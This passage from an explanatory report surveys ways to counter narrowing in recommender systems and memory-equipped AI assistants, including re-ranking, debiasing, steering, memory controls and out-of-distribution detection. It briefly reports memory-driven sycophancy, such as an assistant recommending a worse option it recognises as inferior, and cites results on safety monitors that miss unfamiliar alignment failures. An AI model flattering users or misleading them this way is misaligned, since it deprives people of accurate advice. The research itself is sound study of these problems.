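|---|---|---|
| A, a romance | 0.90 | – |
| B, a very similar romance | 0.85 | 0.9 |
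| C, a documentary | 0.60 | 0.1 |

A ranks first because it has the highest relevance. With λ = 0.7, B scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325, and C scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. The user therefore gets a romance and a documentary instead of the two romances that ranking by relevance alone would have given her. If λ were above about 0.76, B would score higher than C, so a small change in λ can replace half of this list.

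MMR works only as well as its measure of similarity. With the word-based distance that made nearly all news articles look unrelated, the penalty would be close to 0 for every article, so re-ranking would change almost nothing.

A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of items. One can picture each item as an arrow whose length is its relevance and whose direction is its content. Two long arrows at a wide angle span a large area, while two that point almost the same way span hardly any. A DPP gives each set a probability proportional to the square of the area (or, for larger sets, the volume) that its arrows span. For two items with relevance q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, this is

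q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If C is as unlike B as A, the three pairs of films score 0.11 for A and B, 0.29 for A and C, and 0.26 for B and C. A system that picks pairs at random in proportion to their scores shows A and C 44% of the time, B and C 39%, and A and B 17%. Its lists therefore vary from one visit to the next, whereas MMR gives the same list until the scores change. A system that always shows the most probable pair loses this benefit.

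The two methods also differ when an item overlaps with several others. Suppose a list already has two unrelated films, and a third has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them. MMR subtracts the same penalty as it would if the third film resembled only one of them. In a DPP, overlap with both lowers the set's score by 98%, compared with 49% for overlap with one, because the first two films together already cover nearly everything in the third.

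Calibrated re-ranking, which Steck proposed along with the calibration score, aims to match the proportions in the user's history. It looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × KL

where KL is the divergence between the genres in the history and those in the list. Take again the user whose history is 70% romance and 30% action. Suppose every romance has a relevance of 0.8, every action film has 0.6, and λ is 0.5. Replacing one of ten romances with an action film costs 0.1 in weighted relevance, but it cuts the divergence from 1.13 to 0.15, which is worth 0.49. A further replacement costs another 0.1 and is worth only 0.06. The best list therefore has one action film, not the three that her history suggests.

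Calibration can keep a user's minor interests in the recommendations, but it can't introduce new ones. If a user's history is all romance, a list of ten romances gets a perfect calibration score.

### Recommending beyond a user's community

Re-ranking can choose only among candidates that the recommender has already scored well. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, changed the recommender itself. They first sorted users and items into communities, using an algorithm that looks for groups with many interactions inside them and few outside. On data from Gowalla, an app for logging places visited, items from users' own communities made up 78% of their past choices but 90% of their top 20 recommendations, so the recommenders had exaggerated an existing preference.

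CD-CGCN trains a recommender against a second network that predicts a user's or item's community from the recommender's internal representation of it. Training rewards the recommender for predicting choices accurately and for making communities hard to predict, which brings users and items from different communities closer together in that representation. The system then blends the new model's scores with the original model's. The two count equally for a user whose history is of average concentration, and the new model counts for more when the history is more concentrated.

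The researchers compared this with a version of MMR that penalises items from over-represented communities. These are the results for one recommender, LightGCN, on Amazon book data. Recall is the share of users' held-out choices that appeared in the top 20.

| Version | Recommendations from the user's own community | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.8% | 4.16% |
| With MMR re-ranking | 74.4% | 4.14% |
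| CD-CGCN, blended | 74.0% | 4.47% |
| CD-CGCN alone | 62.4% | 4.02% |

The blended version recommended more from outside the user's community and predicted choices slightly better, so variety and accuracy don't always conflict. Accuracy did fall when the researchers dropped the blending and pushed further for variety. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) reduced narrowing almost as much as the blended version with hardly any loss of accuracy, and a company could add it without retraining its model.

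Recommending more items from outside a user's community doesn't necessarily make the list more balanced. On a film dataset, CD-CGCN lowered the share of LightGCN's recommendations that came from the user's own community from 65.1% to 59.4%, but an index of how unevenly the lists were spread across all communities rose slightly, from 0.736 to 0.741. CD-CGCN also raised the index for two of the other three recommenders. MMR lowered both figures for LightGCN.

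Tang and colleagues ran these tests on records of past behaviour. A recommendation counts as correct only if the user later chose the item anyway, so a book she would have loved but never heard of counts as a mistake. About 81% of the held-out choices on Gowalla came from the user's own community, which favours recommenders that stay inside it. The tests also did not follow users over several rounds, which is necessary for studying the feedback loop.

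### Adding random items

A cruder way to interrupt a feedback loop is to replace part of each list with random items. Feng and colleagues tried this in their simulation of film viewers, replacing between 10% and 90% of the recommendations from LightGCN and from TiCoSeRec. They measured the effect with Bubble Escape Potential (BEP), the ratio of the categories that exploring users see to those that passive users see.

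BEP fell slightly as the share of random items increased, reaching its lowest point at about 30%. It returned to its original level only near 70% and then rose above it. With 80% to 90% random items, the systems behaved much like a fully random recommender. Feng and colleagues conclude that mild randomisation doesn't help users escape the bubble and may reinforce it.

Because BEP is a ratio, it could fall and then rise as more random items are added without escape becoming harder for anyone. Suppose the system shows explorers ten categories and passive users eight, which gives a BEP of 1.25. If random items add one category for each group, everyone sees more variety, but BEP falls to 11/9, or 1.22, because passive users started with fewer categories and so gain proportionally more. When nearly all items are random, the remaining difference between the groups probably comes from how many pages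 they browse, which would explain why the ratio climbs again.

The simulated viewers may also have contributed to the dip. Passive users mostly followed their own taste, so they would probably have skipped most of the random films, and the recommender, retrained on their choices, would have learned little from those films. Real people sometimes click on odd things out of boredom, so the dip is better evidence about this ratio and these simulated users than about people. A platform could test this directly by giving a random group of real users lists that include random films and counting the categories they see and choose.

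Random items clearly reduce accuracy. If they replaced 30% of the list, TiCoSeRec's top 20 would probably include the next film watched for about 18% of users, down from 25.7%.

### Asking an assistant for more variety

To restore diversity in an assistant's outputs, a user or developer has to change the request, the settings or the memories, because the assistant has no catalogue from which to draw random items. Tan and colleagues tried all three on MemBubble.

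In one test, a language model reworded each request in ten ways, and the assistant answered each version once. The answers became more varied with every memory system, but also without memory, so the gap between the two remained. Some of the increase may have come from the rewording itself, since ten slightly different questions can have different best answers.

The researchers also tried an instruction that described the model as "a producer of unique answers". It had little effect, probably because each of the ten answers came from a separate conversation, and a model that can't see its earlier answers may give the same "unique" answer every time. Combining the instruction with rewording raised variety slightly more than rewording alone, but all five memory systems still gave less varied answers than the same model without memory.

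Raising the temperature also gave disappointing results. The software divides every word's logit by this setting before converting the logits into probabilities, so a temperature of 2 halves the differences between logits. In the earlier example, a memory raised one musician's logit by 4 and gave that name a 74% chance against 19 others. At a temperature of 2, the chance would drop to 28% and the entropy would recover to 3.9 bits, close to the original 4.3.

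Tan and colleagues saw no such recovery when they varied the temperature of GLM-5.3-flash from 0.1 to 2.0. Raising it above 1.0 added little variety with any memory system. This may be because stored preferences often have a far larger lead than in the example. If the musician's logit were 12 higher than the others, the model would still choose that name more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 2.

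Letting GPT-6-Sol reason longer tended to reduce variety slightly, but retrieving more memories helped some systems. The table shows how many of GPT-5.6 Luna's original 3.56 answer classes each system lost.

| Memory system | Classes lost with 1 item retrieved | With 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| NaiveRAG | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| A-Mem | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| MemoryBank | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| mem0 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

Even the best of these results leaves a quarter of the original classes missing.

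Giving the model the full history left variety unchanged on average, but this remedy would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to process up to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated conversation with every request. It may not preserve personalisation either. A model that overlooks the user's tastes among dozens of conversations does well on MemBubble, where those tastes shouldn't decide the answer, but it might also suggest a steakhouse to a vegetarian. To show that variety and personalisation can coexist, researchers would have to test the same system on requests where the user's tastes should matter and on requests where they shouldn't.

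### Removing memories that don't apply

Wang and colleagues tried a remedy that any developer could add, in which the model first reasons about whether the profile and retrieved memories are necessary for the request. They tested this self-reflection step on five of the models in PRISK, with both profile and memory switched on. In the table, a score of 100 for irrelevant use means that the answers contained no needless personal references, and recall is the share of useful options that the answers included.

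| Model | Irrelevant use, before → after | Recall, before → after | Recall without personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6% → 38.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 | 39.1% → 45.4% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6% → 42.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9% → 53.1% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1% → 36.3% | 71.3% |

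Reflection removed most of Claude Haiku 4.5's irrelevant references, but it restored only 8 of the 52 points of recall lost to personalisation. Across the five models, it restored between 12% and 29% of the lost recall.

The difference probably arises because a profile is often relevant to a request for options. A person's job and health affect how she could earn extra income, so a sensible model will still use them after reflection and shorten the list as before. Reflection worked better against sycophancy, at least for Haiku. Its score rose to 42.5, compared with 52.1 without personalisation. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 34.0, well below its unpersonalised score of 99.8.

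An assistant can recognise a problem without changing its answer. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy caused by memory, an assistant acknowledged that an option called Boreal had better numbers than one called Atlas. It still recommended Atlas, because it treated an old memory as the user's goal.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, changed only the layout of the memories, grouping them by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best layout reduced the leakage of memories from one area into another by 8.8% on average, while the answers stayed as useful. Grouping might stop a model from using a person's love of parties to answer a question about a cat. It would do less for MemBubble's requests, which concern the same category as the stored preference.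 For example, an admiration for Pat Metheny and a request to name a musician both belong under music.

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's internal activity while it answers. They compare this activity with and without the user's history and treat the difference as the effect of personalisation. A small classifier estimates the risk that this effect will cause a factual error. If the risk is above a threshold, the software subtracts the whole effect. Otherwise, it nudges the activity towards a pattern typical of either factual or personal answers, depending on the risk.

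A test of selective steering on personalised models used 1,000 questions, half about facts and half about the user. With Llama 3.1 8B and one profile-based system, accuracy on the factual questions rose from 17.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on the personal ones fell only slightly, from 47.2% to 46.4%. A cruder version that either removed personalisation completely or did nothing reached 80.8% on factual questions but only 37.6% on personal ones. Selective steering can therefore reduce the factual errors that personalisation causes and keep most of its benefit.

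It is unclear whether this method would work for narrowing. The test used two distinct kinds of question, and the classifier had to learn to tell them apart. But the answer to a request for holiday ideas should both reflect the user's tastes and offer a wide range of options, so neither keeping nor removing the whole effect would be right. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which the companies behind closed models have but outside developers don't.

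### Turning memory down

Someone working on a long project may want an assistant to respect earlier decisions one day and give a fresh opinion the next. In *Controllable Memory Usage*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat reliance on memory as something the user can set. They simulated long research and tutoring projects and had a language model rate how much each answer relied on memory, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (very heavily).

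Simply telling models to rely less on memory had little effect. Two small Qwen models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly gave answers rated 4 or 5, whether the instruction asked for low, medium or high reliance. The researchers call this "memory anchoring". In a later test, GPT-5's answers were on average 1.40 points away from the level the user wanted. If users wanted each of the five levels equally often, a model that ignored them and always answered at level 4 would do just as well:

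(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 1.4

Tian and colleagues' method, SteeM, trains the model to follow the setting. Because models rarely produced answers that relied little on memory when asked, the researchers generated answers first, rated how much each one relied on memory, and rewrote the request to ask for exactly that level. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on the 7,000 best examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SteeM matched users' wishes more closely than either instructing the model or hiding some of the memories.

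This direct test on assistants with memory shows that developers can train a model to use the same memories more or less strongly. But relying less on memory doesn't necessarily make outputs more varied, because a model could ignore everything it knows about a user and still suggest the same idea ten times. Repeating each request at every setting, as in MemBubble, would show how much of the lost variety returns.

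### Answering first and personalising afterwards

Another possibility is to write the answer before applying the user's preferences. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) do this with two agents in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. The first agent answers the question without seeing any preferences. The second receives the answer and the preferences, and makes small edits only where needed, such as shortening an explanation for a user who likes brevity.

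When Llama 3 70B had a relevant preference in its prompt, it got 5.6% of the multiple-choice questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one. The two-step method cut this to 1.1%. When the prompt mixed relevant and irrelevant preferences, the method cut the rate from 6.9% to 1.2%.

Each question had one correct answer, so Okite and colleagues could not measure variety. Their design is still promising for preserving variety, because the first agent draws on the same range of answers as an assistant without memory. If a user asked for ways to earn extra income, the first agent could write the full list and the second could move the most suitable options to the top without deleting any. This would be the assistant's equivalent of re-ranking. The design is less certain to work for a request with a single answer. If the first agent named Yo-Yo Ma for the diplomatic event, the second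 would have to keep that answer instead of changing it to Pat Metheny.

### Training and sampling for variety

Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, so a model can do best by repeating whichever answer scores highest. In the diversity-aware training described in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the model writes several answers to the same request, and the reward for each is essentially its quality multiplied by how much it differs from the others.

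Suppose nine of ten answers name Metheny and have a quality of 0.9, while the tenth names somebody else and has a quality of 0.7. If each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the other nine answers that name a different person, each Metheny answer gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and the tenth gets 0.7 × 9/9 = 0.7. Training then makes the tenth answer more likely. If a personalised reward model supplied the quality score, the same rule would encourage an assistant to find several different answers that suit the user. *Beyond Retrieval* proposes adapting diversity-aware methods from research on reasoning to personalised models, but does not test the idea.

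Verbalised sampling, a technique from 2025, requires no training. The software asks the model for several possible answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because all the candidates are in the model's context together, the technique avoids the weakness of asking for a "unique" answer in ten separate conversations. But a profile in the prompt could raise the probability that the model reports for the user's favourite, or keep other candidates off the list. Measuring how much of the benefit remains would require comparing results with and without memory.

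### Leaving the choice to the user

A memory-free chat restores the unpersonalised range of answers for one conversation, as long as the software keeps stored memories out of the prompt. A private mode that only stops the assistant from saving new memories protects the user's privacy but leaves the answers as narrow as before.

An editable profile lets users delete the entries that cause the narrowing and keep the rest. Deleting an outdated entry is safer than only adding a correction, because in some *MemSyco-Bench* cases the old preference still influenced the answer even though the assistant recognised the newer one. A user who no longer likes jazz is therefore better off deleting the old entry as well as stating the new preference.

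Users could also decide in advance what an assistant stores. *AdaMem* (Wang, 2026) gives an assistant plain-language rules about what the user wants it to remember in different contexts, and updates them from feedback. In simulated ten-week stories, its accuracy on questions about the past was 84.35%, compared with 80.0% for mem0, and it stored about 9% less. The test did not measure variety, and storing less won't necessarily increase it, since in MemBubble a single retrieved memory was enough to narrow the answers.

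Wang and colleagues recommend opt-outs, memory deletion and clear notice when an assistant uses personal context. Tian and colleagues cite research in which users wanted ways to regulate an assistant's access to memories, but people may seldom use the controls they want. The donated ChatGPT histories contained few explicit requests to save a memory, which suggests that most of those users let the feature run by itself. However, people who never ask an assistant to remember anything may still delete entries or open memory-free chats.

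People also need a reason to use the control. Someone who asks for a musician once and gets Metheny doesn't see the four names the assistant might have given without memory. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, most people didn't notice that a chatbot favoured their own view. Users who most need broader recommendations may also benefit less from seeking them out. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, deliberate exploration broadened the recommendations less for users with narrow tastes than for users with broad ones.

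An assistant could take some of this burden off the user by adding one labelled suggestion, written without using the profile, to its answers to open-ended requests. This would require generating one extra answer per request, and it would let users see what the personalised suggestions had left out.

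## Out-of-distribution detection as a safeguard

An assistant could also use a profile only when the request resembles those the profile came from. A history of requests about recipes and running gives little reason to adapt an answer about mortgages. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs, such as the mortgage request, that differ from the data used to build a model or a model of one user.

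Researchers developed out-of-distribution detection largely for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into fixed categories and return a label even for something they never learned. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

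Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether OOD detection reduces narrowing. Tan and colleagues, whose benchmark would suit such a test, leave developing effective remedies to future work. On the related problem of catching unsafe behaviour, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found that adding OOD detectors to a safety monitor raised the share of unfamiliar failures it caught from 39% to about 45%. The case for using OOD detection against narrowing rests on how the method works and on a few experiments with related ideas.

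### A score and a threshold

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. It can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm about a familiar one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Developers usually set the threshold using familiar data, because they can't know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. They might choose the value that flags 5% of familiar inputs. The number of unfamiliar inputs the detector then catches depends on how much their scores overlap with those of familiar inputs.

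A common summary of this overlap is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but developers can't use it to work out how many false alarms users will get.

### Five ways to score an input

Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability is the probability that a classifier assigns to its top label. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, because unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones. The value isn't a trustworthy measure of confidence, since random noise can score 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as a general-purpose baseline that is still hard to beat.

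**Energy.** The softmax function turns a classifier's logits, one for each label, into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the result. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the first label a probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −3, although everything in the second set is lower. Energy keeps the lost information:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(fᵢ(x))

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for label i. The two sets have energies of about −10 and −5, and the higher value indicates the less familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real pair of images with softmax probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. They averaged results over six sets of unfamiliar images, with a threshold that let 95% of familiar images through. The softmax score missed 51% of the unfamiliar images and energy missed 33%.

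Both of these scores need a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A user's history has no such list, so a developer would have to either train a classifier to sort requests by topic or measure distances instead.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far a point x is from the average μ of the familiar data, taking into account how much the data vary in each direction:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

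Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the distance to a neural network's internal features.

Suppose software places a vegetarian's recipe requests on two unrelated scales, difficulty and amount of meat, with her average at (0, 0). She asks for both easy and hard recipes, so difficulty has a variance of 4, while meat has a variance of only 0.25. A request for a much harder recipe than usual, at (3, 0), has a distance of √(3²/4) = 1.5. A request for a meat dish, at (0, 2), has a distance of √(2²/0.25) = 4. The meat dish is closer to her average in a straight line, at 2 units instead of 3, but it is a much more unusual request for her.

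If her requests follow a bell curve on each scale, the share at distance d or more is exp(−d²/2). About a third of her requests are at least as unusual as the difficult recipe, but only about one in 3,000 is as unusual as the meat dish. A threshold of 2.45 would flag 5% of her ordinary requests.

**Nearest neighbours.** A user may have several separate interests whose average resembles none of them. If half of someone's requests are at −5 (gardening) and half at 5 (jazz), a request at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, though this person has never asked anything like it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) instead uses the distance to the k-th closest stored example, which is 5 here for any k. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, and according to the paper, software can search billions of stored images in milliseconds.

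**Perplexity.** For text, a developer can train a language model on familiar conversations and measure how improbable a new one is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ ln p(token i | earlier tokens)]

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single odd one. If every token in a 100-token text has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lowering one token's probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity only to 2.13. Feng and colleagues observed this effect in their study of safety monitors.

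Distance and perplexity both need reference data. According to *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026), estimating the necessary statistics directly from a language model's training data is impractical. One user's history is easy to process but may be too small. If each request is represented by an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 500,000 separate entries, and 50 conversations are too few to estimate them reliably. A nearest-neighbour score is probably the better choice for most users.

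### Withholding the profile

The most direct use of a detector is to decide whether to personalise an answer. The software scores how much each request differs from the user's past requests. If the score is above a threshold, it leaves the profile out of the prompt, so the user gets the model's general range of answers. A cruder version could use the areas of life, such as health or finance, into which Hannoon and colleagues sort memories. If a request concerns an area with no memories, the software would add no memories to the prompt.

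The closest experiment to this doesn't use OOD detection. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, had language models judge whether each stored preference should apply to a request. They used RPEval and BenchPreS, a benchmark in which the right choice depends on matters such as the task and the recipient. From the model's probabilities they calculated a score:

s = ln p(apply) − ln p(suppress)

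The model applies the preference when s is above 0. The models did well when this decision was their only task. On BenchPreS, Gemma-4-31B correctly suppressed 99% of the preferences that didn't fit. But when it wrote answers directly, it used those same preferences heavily, with an average leakage of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Jang and colleagues found that telling a model it would also have to write an answer shifted its score towards applying a preference. In the most extreme case, the average score rose by 5.2, which multiplies the odds by about 175. The AUROC hardly changed, so the models could still tell fitting preferences from unfitting ones but were in effect using the wrong threshold. Subtracting the average shift from the score raised the share of unfitting preferences that Ministral-3-8B suppressed on BenchPreS from 15% to 71%.

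Making the decision in a separate call to the model also worked. The table gives results for the largest and smallest of the four main models. Leakage measures the use of preferences that don't fit, and fulfilment measures the use of those that do.

| Model and benchmark | Leakage, direct answer | Leakage, separate decision | Fulfilment, direct → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, BenchPreS | 9.44 | 1.06 | 8.23 → 8.22 |
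| Gemma-4-31B, RPEval | 8.30 | 5.23 | 8.18 → 8.10 |
| Ministral-3-8B, BenchPreS | 9.33 | 2.71 | 7.05 → 8.31 |
| Ministral-3-8B, RPEval | 8.05 | 4.47 | 6.78 → 6.98 |

This is good evidence that a gate in front of the answer can remove unwanted personalisation without losing the useful kind, although a fair amount of leakage remained on RPEval. The researchers didn't measure variety. Their gate also applies a better test than an OOD detector does, because it checks whether the preference fits the request. A request can be unusual for a user while her preferences still apply to it, as when a vegetarian asks about food in Mongolia for the first time.

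### What to do instead of personalising

After an alarm, the assistant could drop the profile, ask a question, or offer options that don't all depend on the stored preference. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied which response people want. In their example, a user starts out preferring savoury food. Some time later she brings up trips to bakeries in her area, and in the end she tells the assistant that sweet things have grown on her. Her original preference goes from established to uncertain to revised.

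The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators for each, and asked them to choose between replies.

| What the reply does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the stored preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
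| Changes course on the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly wanted the assistant to stop relying on a doubtful preference, but they had no single favourite among the alternatives. Offering options looks the most useful for restoring variety, and people chose it about a quarter of the time when the preference was uncertain or revised.

Across eight models, acting on the user's old preference was the main strategy in 59% of replies when that preference was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. The models could recognise a suitable reply, since they picked one from four candidates 82% of the time under uncertainty (guessing would give 50%). Only 37% of the replies they wrote themselves were suitable.

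Prompting with rules, examples or step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, and sometimes made models cautious even about settled preferences. Training helped more. For four open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall share of suitable replies from 48% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for matching people's choices in each situation raised it to 65.5%.

Another result supports using a separate detector. When Dey and colleagues told the models which strategy to use on a given turn, the models used it 95% of the time. A component outside the model could therefore choose the strategy and tell the model to use it. But that component would have to detect when a preference had become doubtful, and a request about bakeries from someone who often discusses food is not out-of-distribution.

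### Distrusting the reward model

A personalised reward model can also be unreliable when it has little data on the user or when an answer is unlike any it has scored. A detector could flag these cases so that the system relies more on a general reward model or asks for feedback before adapting further. This might prevent the system from settling early on a wrong estimate of the user's preferences.

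Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, build such doubt into the model itself. Their method, VRF, gives each user a weight for each of several styles, such as conciseness or empathy, much like the simple reward model described earlier. Earlier methods estimated the weights as if they were certain. VRF represents the user as a bell-shaped distribution, which is wider when the evidence is weaker. Each of the user's past choices between two answers supplies an estimate with its own variance, and they combine as

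1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²

With a variance of 1 for each choice, one choice gives a combined variance of 1 and four give 0.25. This formula registers how many choices there are and how clear each one is, but not whether they conflict. Mixed tastes come in at the next step, where VRF predicts which of two answers the user will prefer:

P = sigmoid[m / √(1 + πv/8)]

Here m is the first answer's average lead across the styles, using the user's weights, and v is how much that lead varies between styles. The sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. If the first answer leads by 1 point on both conciseness and empathy, v is 0 and P is 73%. If it leads by 4 on conciseness but trails by 2 on empathy, and the user weights them equally, m is still 1 but v is 9 and P falls to 62%. Such doubtful cases have less influence on the model during training.

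VRF predicted people's choices slightly better than competing methods. On PRISM, a dataset with an average of only 5.7 conversations per user, it correctly predicted 61.6% of choices by people it had not trained on, compared with 60.2% for a model that ignored who was choosing. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy. The average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7.

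None of this necessarily makes answers more varied, and Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether it does. Dividing m by a positive number never changes which answer scores higher. The user's uncertainty can shift her weights a little, but a system that always picks the highest score will still give her the same answer each time, though its estimate of whether she'll like it will better reflect the uncertainty.

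*Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) shows why a developer might distrust a reward model. Zhang and He generated up to 30 candidate texts for each request and had a reward model choose one. They measured quality by word overlap with the user's actual text. On a product-review task, reward models trained on individual users gave nearly constant scores for 25% of the users. On a task of writing titles for academic papers, these models tended to rank worse candidates higher for 37% of the requests.

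Adding a learned variance largely fixed both problems. Across five tasks, the share of users with nearly constant scores fell from 15% to 0%, and the share of requests with backward rankings fell from 25% to 6%. On news headlines, the variance was high where the model's errors were large, which made it a reasonable warning signal. But the benefit came from using the variance in training. Zhang and He found that also using it to choose answers was no better than picking the answer with the highest expected score.

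On the headline task, the reward models tended to fail on users for whom the candidate texts were all about equally good, which left little to learn from. These failures weren't especially tied to unfamiliar users. Such a user can be entirely typical, in which case an OOD detector would have no basis for flagging her.

A developer could use the uncertainty about a user's weights to vary the answers, by drawing the weights at random from their distribution for each answer. Users the system has little data on would then get a wider range of answers than users it has a lot of data on. This would be worth testing because it acts on the choice of answer, where narrowing happens.

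### Watching for drift

The third use applies detection to the system's outputs rather than the user's queries. The system compares what it has recently shown the user with a reference distribution of topics or viewpoints. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system could weaken the personalisation, bring back topics that have disappeared, or show the user what has changed.

The result depends on the reference used. The hypothetical feed of cooking and politics items, described earlier, went from an even split on day 1 to 84–16 on day 5 and 88–12 on day 6. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.13 between days 1 and 6, but only 0.002 between days 5 and 6. A detector that compares each day with the day before would probably never raise an alarm, although the feed loses nearly half its entropy in under a week. The reference therefore has to stay fixed or come from another source, such as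 what the user would see without personalisation.

A fixed reference can instead flag legitimate changes, such as a new parent's feed filling up with advice about babies. The divergence is also symmetric, so a feed that widened from 88–12 to an even split would score the same 0.13, and set off the same alarm, as one that narrowed from an even split to 88–12. To tell whether the user's range has shrunk or grown, the software has to calculate the entropy of both distributions. Since entropy already measures diversity, the OOD score adds little.

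### Narrow answers look normal

The main objection to OOD detection as a safeguard is that narrow answers are usually typical. In the diplomatic-event example, nine of GPT-5.6 Luna's ten answers with memory named Pat Metheny. If those shares are the model's true probabilities, choosing Metheny has a perplexity of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, and choosing anyone else has a perplexity of at least 1/0.1 = 10. A detector that blocked unusual answers would remove the only answer that didn't name Metheny.

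Distances have the same weakness, because an OOD score describes one item at a time and variety is a property of a set of items. In the recipe example, if every suggestion sat exactly at the user's average, the suggestions would be as narrow as possible, but each would score 0.

Checking requests instead of answers avoids this problem but has another. Tan and colleagues' requests put a familiar category in a new scenario, and narrowing occurs there because the stored preference is similar enough to the request for the memory system to retrieve it. A detector based on the same kind of similarity would tend to classify those requests as familiar. It would work best on requests unlike anything in the user's history, for which a good retrieval system should retrieve little anyway.

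Hendrycks and Gimpel's results with text show that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested whether its softmax scores could distinguish that newspaper's text from other text. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles. Newer scores may do better, but the difficulty isn't specific to one score, because familiar and slightly unfamiliar inputs overlap.

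Even if a detector withheld memory for 20% of Tan and colleagues' requests, average class entropy with mem0 would rise only from 0.61 bits to about 0.73, assuming those requests had lost as much variety as the rest. That is still far below the 1.19 bits without memory.

### How false alarms accumulate

Even with a good detector, most alarms can be false if the problem it looks for is rare. The table shows the results over 1,000 requests for a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of the requests to which a profile shouldn't apply and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

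| Requests the profile shouldn't affect | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 46% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 7% |

The detector's AUROC would be the same in every row. Only the base rate differs, and nobody has measured it for real users of an assistant. Someone who makes ten requests a day would reach 1,000 in just over three months. At the third row's base rate, she would get a false alarm about every two days, and three in four alarms would be false. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 10, but if it caught only half of the 20 real cases, outputs would still be narrowed in the other 10.

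The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. If it removes the whole profile, the assistant could suggest meat to a vegetarian. If it makes the assistant ask a question, the user loses only a few seconds, but in Dey and colleagues' study hardly anyone wanted a question when the preference was already clear. Adding one general suggestion to the personalised answer, as proposed earlier, is probably the safest response, since it does little harm when the alarm is wrong.

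False alarms also cluster when a user does something new. In the study of safety monitors, a monitor with a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations after the researchers translated them into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference data cut that rate to 7.6%. The same fix would work for a user who takes up a new hobby. But regularly adding recent outputs to a drift detector's reference data would also make a slow narrowing count as normal.

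### Measuring diversity directly

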